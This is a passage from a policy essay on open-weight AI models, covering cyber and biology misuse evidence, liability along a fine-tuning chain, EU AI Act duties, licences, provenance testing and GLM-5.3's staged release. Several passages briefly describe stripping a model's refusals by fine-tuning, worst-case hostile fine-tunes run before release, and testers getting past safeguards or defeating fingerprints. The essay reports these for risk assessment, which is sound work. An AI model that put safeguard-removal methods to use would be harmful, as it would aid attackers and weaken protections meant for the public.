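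That observation is probably right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Providers find misuse in their own logs and publish reports about it, whereas developers have no logs of how private copies are used. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with rented models and 100 with private copies, and investigators could identify the model in half of the attacks with rented models but only a twentieth of those with private copies. The record would then show 50 attacks with rented models and five with private copies. Image models leave more public traces, such as shared adapters and forum posts, which may partly explain why the evidence against them is so much stronger.

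In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of change, and that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world more or less fine. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including one in the programming language PHP, and people nicknamed the wave "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence ahead for people who had not expected any.

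Black October is weak evidence about open weights, because security researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported at the time. A disclosure can also mean that defenders found the flaw before attackers did. Lambert points out that Epoch's Firefox attack would still have required victims to visit a web page. An expert quoted by Axios in June said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was not very good, and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. That was before GLM-5.3, and criminals' skill can improve quickly. But so far, it is much clearer that benchmark scores have risen than that open-weight models are causing more damage.

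### Permanent copies and better-armed defenders

AISI calls the risk from releasing highly cyber-capable weights "persistent and irreversible" because nobody can recall the copies. If the tests before release missed something dangerous, it remains in every copy.

Copies of released weights are permanent, but the risk they add can fall over time. A model that finds a certain set of flaws becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws, and it adds no risk once a better model is equally easy to get. GPT-2, for example, still circulates, but nobody worries about it. The risk falls less when the target can't be repaired. Some hospitals run equipment that will never get another update, and no update can stop a person's face from being used in abusive images, so Stable Diffusion is about as useful for making those images now as it was when it came out.

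Marginal risk is also an imperfect guide to decisions because the baseline moves with every release. If each of five models raises attackers' success rate by 2 percentage points over the one before, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet together they have added 10 points. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would miss some of the cumulative increase. Comparing it with a world that had no capable open-weight models would include that increase, but would also attribute to Z.ai the effects of other developers' earlier releases. An assessment therefore needs both comparisons.

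Supporters of open weights reply that the same models also help defenders, who can run them on confidential systems without a provider's permission. The best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against the July intruder. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Even Anthropic, in its critical report on GLM-5.3, accepts that the model's abilities can help people who secure systems.

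Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this argument is overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. An attacker also needs only one flaw that works, while the hospital has to deal with all of them. But the company that makes the hospital's software has the source code and plenty of time to search it for flaws before selling it. Open weights probably help such companies more than they help attackers, and do least for organizations that depend on old software and have no security staff.

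If developers kept weights closed, they could still give vetted defenders access to better models. But defenders would depend on the developer's judgment about who qualifies, and applying for access would have been little use to Hugging Face, which needed help over a weekend. Z.ai tried a brief version of vetted access, giving selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws but far too short for most organizations to install the fixes.

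### Biology

In biology, tests of open-weight models have measured how often the models answer sensitive questions better than how much those answers would help an attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often than US models did, but it graded compliance and level of detail, not accuracy. A confident wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure even though it wouldn't help an attacker.

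A better measure is uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than without it. Early trials found little uplift. In January 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a set of tasks related to biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND study published the same month also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without language models.

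Newer models have improved people's plans more than older ones did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and released it with stricter safeguards.

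Laboratory work has proved harder to improve, and a written plan that scores well may still fail because its author can't keep cells alive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks similar to steps in making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible.

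These trials tested closed models, so they show how much a given level of ability helps, not how much publishing weights adds. OpenAI tested the effect of publishing weights more directly before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, as a hostile owner might, and compared it with other models. It remained weaker than OpenAI's own o3, which people could already rent with safeguards, and did only slightly better than existing open-weight models. On that evidence, the release added little. But CAISI judges GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, a much newer model than o3, so the gpt-oss result is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

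A lag of a few months also helps defenders less in biology than in computing. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and stockpiles and better ventilation take years. Defenders also can't use a model to find and repair every weakness in the human body before an attack.

Recorded cases of harm might show how much open weights add to fraud, but they won't settle how much open weights add to the risk of a biological attack. Few people would attempt one, but a single success could kill a great many. If open weights created a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without one. Governments that wait for recorded cases before acting would probably see none in that time, much as they would if the risk were zero.

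## Who answers for a modified model

Most harm from modified models will be more ordinary than a biological attack. Suppose a woman writes to her clinic at eleven at night about a tight chest and an aching left arm. The clinic's AI assistant labels her message "Routine", nobody rings her until the next afternoon, and by then a heart attack has done permanent damage.

### From the developer to the clinic

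Six organizations contributed to that label. A developer trained an open-weight model and published it on a repository, a site that stores and distributes model files. A small company fine-tuned the model on 2,000 invented patient messages, merged the adapter into it and posted the result under a new name. A host ran that version on its servers. A software firm built it into a messaging app, with a setting that let "Routine" messages wait overnight without a nurse checking them. The clinic bought the app and turned the setting on.

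| Organization | What it knew | What it could have done | Records it may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model did on general tests, but nothing about the clinic | Tested medical answers or warned against medical use | Training data and test results |
| Repository | The uploader's account and what the model's page said | Required the page to name the original model | Upload dates and file hashes |
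| Fine-tuner | That few of its examples described heart attacks | Added more of them and tested the model on new messages | Examples, settings and test scores |
| Host | Which version it ran and how far it had compressed the weights | Compared the compressed version with the original | Requests, if its contract lets it keep them |
| Product builder | What the app was for and that a clinic could skip the nurse | Made the nurse's check compulsory, or sent all chest pain to a doctor | System prompt, software versions and app logs |
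| Clinic | That nobody was reading "Routine" messages at night | Left the setting off | The patient's message, the label and the staff rota |

Each of these organizations could reasonably have thought that another was checking. Suppose the fine-tuner's tests would catch 70 percent of errors like this, the builder's tests 50 percent and a nurse 90 percent. If the three checks are independent, 1.5 percent of such errors reach a patient (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1). If the builder skips its tests because the fine-tuner published good scores, and the clinic skips the nurse's check because the app has been reliable, 30 percent do.

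Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, warns that no one may end up taking responsibility in this way. It lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and divides them among developers, fine-tuners, hosts and app builders. It also separates misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use by people who are misguided or badly informed. The clinic's case is closer to recklessness, so better documentation, such as a warning on the model's page, might have prevented it, though a warning would not stop someone who intended harm.

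To find the cause, an investigator would have to run the message again with the same weights, compression, system prompt and temperature, and three companies hold that information. If the developer's original model gets the label right and the fine-tuned version gets it wrong, the fine-tuning is probably at fault. If the fine-tuned version fails only after compression, the host is probably at fault. One rerun is not enough, because a model that labels this message "Routine" 5 percent of the time still has a 36 percent chance of getting it right in all of 20 reruns.

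If the model were closed and tuned through its provider's API, one company would act as developer, repository, fine-tuner and host. It could identify the exact version and rerun the message in an afternoon. But it might delete its logs of the exchange before the patient found a lawyer, and it would be investigating itself. Using the API also would not change the fact that the builder offered the setting and the clinic switched it on.

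### Whether responsibility should follow control

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the free web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that whoever controlled a choice should answer for it. Developers would answer for training, testing and release; repositories for what they show about a model's origin; builders for permissions and human approval; and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with drink-driving law in the United States. Drivers have a legal alcohol limit, but in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable for a crash the customer causes.

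The principle gives a sensible first answer in the clinic's case. The builder and the clinic controlled the last check and removed it, while the developer could not have known that the app existed. The principle works less well when one party has control and another has the relevant knowledge. The clinic controlled the setting but could not have known how few heart attacks were in the training examples, while the fine-tuner, who did know, had no say over the setting. A fair rule would also have to cover what each party should have told the next.

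The essay argues that a developer is responsible for choosing to publish weights, even though publishing them gives up control. Without that responsibility, the principle might seem to reward the developer for making misuse harder to stop. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for a stronger duty. Developers should reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use whether or not they release the weights, and they should not leave out a safeguard just because someone can remove it. MacCarthy adds that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through distillation or fine-tuning.

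That argument is persuasive for accidents, because a company building a patient app has no reason to remove a model's safeguards and may depend on them. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because the attacker removes the safeguards first. The comparison with closed models also leaves out the provider's filters.

The party with control may also be impossible to find or unable to pay. If the fine-tuner posted its model under a false name and has since deleted the account, holding the fine-tuner liable won't compensate the patient. She bears the whole loss unless the law shifts some of it to a company that had less control.

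### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. The Act defines a model's "provider" as the organization that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers whoever runs the model for customers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads its model to a repository, the provider is the developer rather than the repository.

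Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they put a model on the EU market. But if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product sold there becomes the model's legal provider. A developer in Beijing or California could therefore use one sentence in a licence to pass its duties to a small European software firm, which would then have to describe training data it has never seen.

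The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider's duties depend on whether the model meets the Act's definition of open source and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
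|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

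A model with downloadable weights qualifies for the exemption in the third column only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without payment, and its developer publishes information on its architecture and use. The Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require extra terms above a certain scale of use. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test because it requires a separate agreement for larger companies that sell access to models. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 passes. A licence may still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out certain users.

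A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however open it is. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their legal providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It may use these powers only rarely. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers from the Commission's AI Office, which has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to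 use formal powers when talks fail.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A fine-tuner above that threshold usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original has systemic risk, that fine-tuner must instead meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

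For many language models, training computation is roughly

C = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights that each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for two operations per weight to calculate the output and four to work out the gradients. In February 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5, the first model in the series that includes GLM-5.3, used about 40 billion of its weights for each token and had trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

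6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) = 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.3 × 10²⁴. Later versions had more training, which would raise the line. The table applies the formula to training runs of three sizes on this model.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic example's LoRA run: 2,000 examples, three passes | 1.8 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | About 5 million times |
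| The shop example's reinforcement learning: 16,000 attempts | 24 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | About 400,000 times |
| A million attempts at long coding tasks | 75 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | About 130 times |

These figures slightly overstate LoRA's computation, because LoRA skips one of the gradient calculations. They also leave out the computation for generating attempts, which would add about a third to the last two rows. Neither correction matters much. When someone retrains the same model, P and the 6 cancel, so crossing the threshold takes a third of the original number of tokens, or 9.5 trillion. At the November price for training GLM-5.3 on Tinker, that would cost about $139 million. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first and called the threshold forward-looking.

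The threshold can be much lower if the original developer doesn't disclose how much computation it used, so a fine-tuner could take on duties it would otherwise avoid. A fine-tuner that cannot find out or estimate the original computation uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The second figure is 3.3 × 10²², about 70 times lower than the threshold calculated for GLM-5. The million coding attempts would use more than half of that amount.

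The formula also leaves some doubt about how to count GLM-5.3's own training compute. The Commission gives it for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token, and bases it on the total number of weights. With GLM-5.3's 753 billion, the result would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, far above the systemic-risk line of 10²⁵. But the Commission's more general method counts the operations actually performed, which supports using only the 40 billion weights active for each token. By that count, pretraining stayed below the line, and Z.ai would have had to generate and train on about another 10 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission does not require developers to count the training of a separate value model, such as Z.ai's, or of a teacher model used for distillation.

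If that estimate is about right, a model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview on exploit tests could qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, and its test results would be a good reason to consider doing so.

A bigger weakness of the threshold is that it measures computation rather than behaviour. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* criticizes it for missing changes that need little computing but greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. For example, a run as small as the clinic's can remove a model's refusals. In principle the Commission could treat this as a significant change in systemic risk, because the computing figure is only an indication. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, likewise calls the figure a rule of thumb and says the core test is whether the change is significant.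 But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass one third, so a fine-tuner below that figure has little reason to think they are a provider.

That leaves the original developer responsible for more. The Commission shifts duties to those who make large modifications partly because the developer can't reasonably foresee how these changes will affect the risk. By implication, a developer whose model has systemic risk should foresee small modifications, including the removal of refusals, and allow for them in its assessment before release.

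Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's guide, explains how companies can also divide the work by contract. This suits a customer that negotiates access to a model, but someone who downloads weights under a standard licence has usually never spoken to the developer. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission considers who controls the weights in deciding whether the customer or the API company modified it, so it may well decide that the API company did.

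### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted on 8 July, amended many parts of the AI Act. Its preamble lists no change to the duties in the table above. The one-third test comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. The amendments affect companies further down the chain more.

The Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A firm that sells a triage app in the EU is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, even if its fine-tuning is far below the threshold for models. It will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the oversight duty applies directly to a setting that skips the nurse. The omnibus postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because the technical standards were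 late.

Once the rules apply, the app's builder and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Act exempts people who publish free tools and components from this requirement, but not those who publish general-purpose models. It is unclear how a small firm that downloaded a model would get such an agreement from a large developer abroad. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

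The omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A seller breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The preamble mentions open-source release as a factor in deciding what corrections a seller can reasonably make after someone gets around the safeguards.

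Training an adapter for one person's face takes little effort, and using somebody else's takes only a download. If courts consider adding an adapter a "significant" modification, this part of the ban will pose little risk to developers of open image models. If they don't, a developer may have to prevent a use that it can't control after release. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which excludes people acting privately, so prosecutors would have to pursue someone making such images at home under criminal law.

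### Suing for damages

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the patient, who has to claim damages under civil law. A new EU product liability directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and states that software, including AI, is a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely. The court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

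These rules would help the patient because she wouldn't have to find out which of six organizations caused the error. She could sue the app's builder for the failure of the whole product. If several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it. The clinic provides a service rather than a product, so she would normally have to prove it was negligent under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about negligent use of AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

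The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a triage model is probably exempt, but a company that builds that model into a paid app is liable for its defects. The position of a business like Z.ai is less certain, because it gives the weights away but also sells access to the same model, and a free release attracts customers. Courts will have to decide whether such a release is commercial activity. They may also have to decide whether a file of weights is software, because the directive does not treat mere information as a product.

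A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee and increases the risk, regardless of the computing power used. A LoRA run costing $26 could make the fine-tuner liable as a manufacturer even though its compute is five million times below the AI Act's threshold. The fine-tuner can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part it did not change, but that is hard to do when a merged adapter has altered matrices throughout the model.

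American law is less settled and varies by state. To prove negligence, the patient must show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. The developer would reply that it couldn't foresee this app, and that the fine-tuner's and clinic's decisions broke the chain of causation. Under product liability, she could claim that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. A component maker is normally liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product. This rule favours a developer that only published general-purpose weights.

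Two New York cases about machinery suggest how courts might treat removed safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that somebody else had made unsafe. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing the guard. By analogy, a developer might not be liable for the acts of someone who strips out a model's refusals, but it could be liable for failing to warn that ordinary fine-tuning weakens them. Other states have different rules, and software, unlike a machine, costs almost nothing to alter.

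American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and let his mother pursue Google as a possible component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on how to divide responsibility between them.

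### State laws and safe harbours

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar. By the estimate above, GLM-5's pretraining took about one-fifteenth of California's threshold, and the clinic's fine-tuner would be far below it. A patient can't sue for damages under SB 53's reporting rules, although a published safety plan might help her show what a careful developer should have done.

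Another California law, AB 316, is more useful to her. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable.

Some developers would like a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, instead proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Leading American companies want this protection so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. This exchange might produce more American open-weight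 models, but antitrust protection would not determine who pays when a fine-tuned version of one injures somebody.

A safe harbour could shield a developer from liability for injuries if it had tested its model, published the results and warned about known weaknesses. This would give developers a reason to do that work and make it less risky for small ones to publish models. It would also leave an injured patient with fewer companies to sue, possibly only a fine-tuner with no money. Compulsory insurance for companies that sell medical apps could cover such claims, though the companies would probably pass the cost on to customers. The value of a safe harbour would depend on the tests it required, because a developer could pass an easy test and still publish a dangerous model.

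### Licences, use policies and model cards

Developers also try to control later use through their own documents. Some licences forbid certain uses, unlike permissive ones such as MIT and Apache 2.0. An acceptable use policy may be part of the licence or, like Inkling's, separate from it. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards, licences and acceptable use policies of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 307 of them. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so demand from users does not seem to push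 developers to write more.

The researchers also found safety information in 376 cards, but they identified it by searching for words on a list of safety topics, and a card can mention security without reporting any tests. Many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing how or when it failed. Developers also seldom explained which other models had supplied their training data. Someone choosing a base model for a triage app often can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from, or whether anyone has checked that it persists after fine-tuning.

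A usage policy separate from the licence may have little legal force. The Apache licence gives everyone broad rights and sets the conditions for passing the work on, which leaves hardly any room for another document to take some of those rights away. Inkling combines an Apache licence with a separate policy, as do many Qwen models, whose cards don't mention Alibaba's usage policy. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a person could have read through a link but never saw or accepted.

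Even restrictions inside a licence have an uncertain legal basis. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which protects human authorship. Chae and colleagues think that weights are unlikely to qualify because a training algorithm produces them, although no court has settled the question. If they are right, a developer would have to rely on contract, which binds the person who agreed to it but not necessarily someone who later gets the file from them.

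Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 written for models, with the use policy attached and rules on outputs, distillation and training data. They would add a standard safety card that records a model's ancestry and how it behaves under realistic misuse. They accept that developers may describe their own models too favorably and that violations are hard to detect, so they want repositories to show warnings before a download and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Use restrictions can influence companies with lawyers and reputations, though they will not deter a determined criminal. A clear statement that a model is unfit for triage would also be strong evidence against a builder that ignored it.

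### Tracing where a model came from

All these documents can get lost when someone merges an adapter and posts the result under a new name. The simplest remedy is a lineage record that names the original model, its exact version and every later change. Hugging Face has a field for this, but uploaders fill it in themselves. A hash identifies an exact copy, but changing even one of 753 billion weights changes the hash.

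Investigators can instead compare how models behave. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, describes a test that requires only sending prompts to the models. It gives the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, counts how often they choose the same next token, and checks whether they agree more than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the actual descendants. The largest model tested had about 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

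Error rates like these are low enough to justify starting an inquiry but too high to settle a lawsuit. Suppose a test finds 85 percent of real descendants and wrongly flags 8 percent of unrelated models. In a trial with 100 of each, it flags 93 models, 85 of them correctly. If a developer then searches 1,000 models that include only 20 descendants, the test flags 17 of the descendants and about 78 unrelated models, so fewer than one in five flagged models is a real descendant.

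A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. Many fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning, but few of their designers had tested them against someone trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues bypassed all ten schemes they examined while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to identify a careless company than a criminal trying to hide a model's origin.

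Even a perfect match would identify only the original model. In the clinic's case, that would lead the patient's lawyer to the developer, which had less to do with the error than the fine-tuner, the builder or the clinic did. The lawyer would still need the fine-tuner's 2,000 examples and the record of who turned off the nurse's check.

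## Rules on whether and how weights are released

Until a model's weights are published, the developer holds every copy and can correct the model, delete it or test it for longer. After publication, other people can copy and modify the weights, and the developer cannot change their copies.

The main argument for rules that apply before release is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights. Withholding a harmless model means losing some research and business, but the developer can still publish it later. Few such rules exist. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish the weights of an advanced model. One company may therefore publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

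A company that holds every copy of its model's weights also has to protect them from theft. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Officials at those meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

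### Testing what a hostile owner could make

Many safety tests measure how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. That is reasonable for a model behind an API, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to know what it can do after someone has tried hard to make it dangerous.

Before publishing a new model's weights, a developer can test whether the model would help someone attack a hospital. It first removes the refusals, so that the model attempts every task. Then it trains the model on hacking exercises, rewards success, and supplies the tools an attacker would have, such as a browser and a command line. Finally, it compares the result with models that people can already get. Publishing the weights probably adds little risk if the modified model does no better than those, and if it does much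 better, the developer can still withhold the weights.

OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025 and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Besides the biology version, its researchers trained one on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Both versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous ability. OpenAI concluded that a release would not substantially advance what people could do with open weights, which contributed to its decision to publish.

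Outside experts, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, reviewed the method before the release and recommended changes, only some of which OpenAI made. The argument is still open to criticism because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's filters and logs, so a weaker model without them might be more useful to an attacker. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and had an interest in passing it. Even so, it was the only developer in Casper and colleagues' survey to publish such a test.

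A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on how much training the testers do. Within two months of GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai's further post-training had more than doubled its score on ExploitBench. A short hostile fine-tune in June would probably have missed much of that improvement. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but they can keep trying for years, using methods invented after the developer's tests.

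Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate p that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

Even if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent. An attacker can buy 3,600 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for $1,000, and at that rate about 36 of them would succeed.

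Outsiders can do some of this work. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by a commentary account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, points out that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, while testing one takes far fewer. Research groups and governments can therefore use ordinary tests to check a developer's safety claims, even if they couldn't build the model themselves. But a worst-case test on the scale of GLM-5.3's post-training would be a large training project. And if outsiders get the weights only on release day, their findings come too late to affect the decision to release them.

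### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

A developer can also release a model in stages and watch for problems while it can still halt the release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small while outsiders tested it. Short delays between unveiling a model and publishing its weights are common anyway. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. Whether a delay improves safety depends on what the developer does during it.

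When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model if their maintainers asked. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. The weights appeared on 28 August.

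Two weeks is enough to run a large set of tests, try several hostile fine-tunes and fix obvious gaps in the model's refusals. A security partner could examine the software it knew best and warn its makers. Z.ai could also have decided not to publish, but it had announced the schedule before it had the results, and it isn't clear what result would have changed its mind.

Stronger refusals protect against careless users more than determined ones. Anthropic's testers still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated attacks. The delay didn't give defenders much time either. If a four-month lag leaves a hospital exposed for two months, the delay would have shortened that to about six weeks. To protect the hospital completely, Z.ai would have had to wait the full two months, and a competitor might have published a similar model in the meantime.

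Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after publication, but it did keep one legal condition. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, while GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which allows commercial use and fine-tuning. According to *GLM-5.3*, a Chinese news report on the release, an organization with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before it sells access to the model. This condition affects the largest cloud companies but not criminal gangs. Like the similar condition in Kimi K3's licence, it probably disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

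### American law on published weights

The US government has studied the release of model weights for years without requiring developers to ask permission. In a 2024 report, NTIA advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access, if the risks grew. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

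The Commerce Department came closest to regulating weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not cover published weights. The department rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang report that no replacement had appeared as of August 2026, and conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights.

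American export rules cover technology and software but generally exclude information that is already public, such as a file anyone can download from an open website. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang think this exclusion covers weights on Hugging Face. A practical reason for the exclusion is that requiring a licence for such files would mainly hinder people who obey the law.

Sending unpublished weights to a customer abroad can be an export, and the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline treated even foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The moment before publication might be one. An American company about to publish its weights might have to stop if the Commerce Department sent it a similar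 order.

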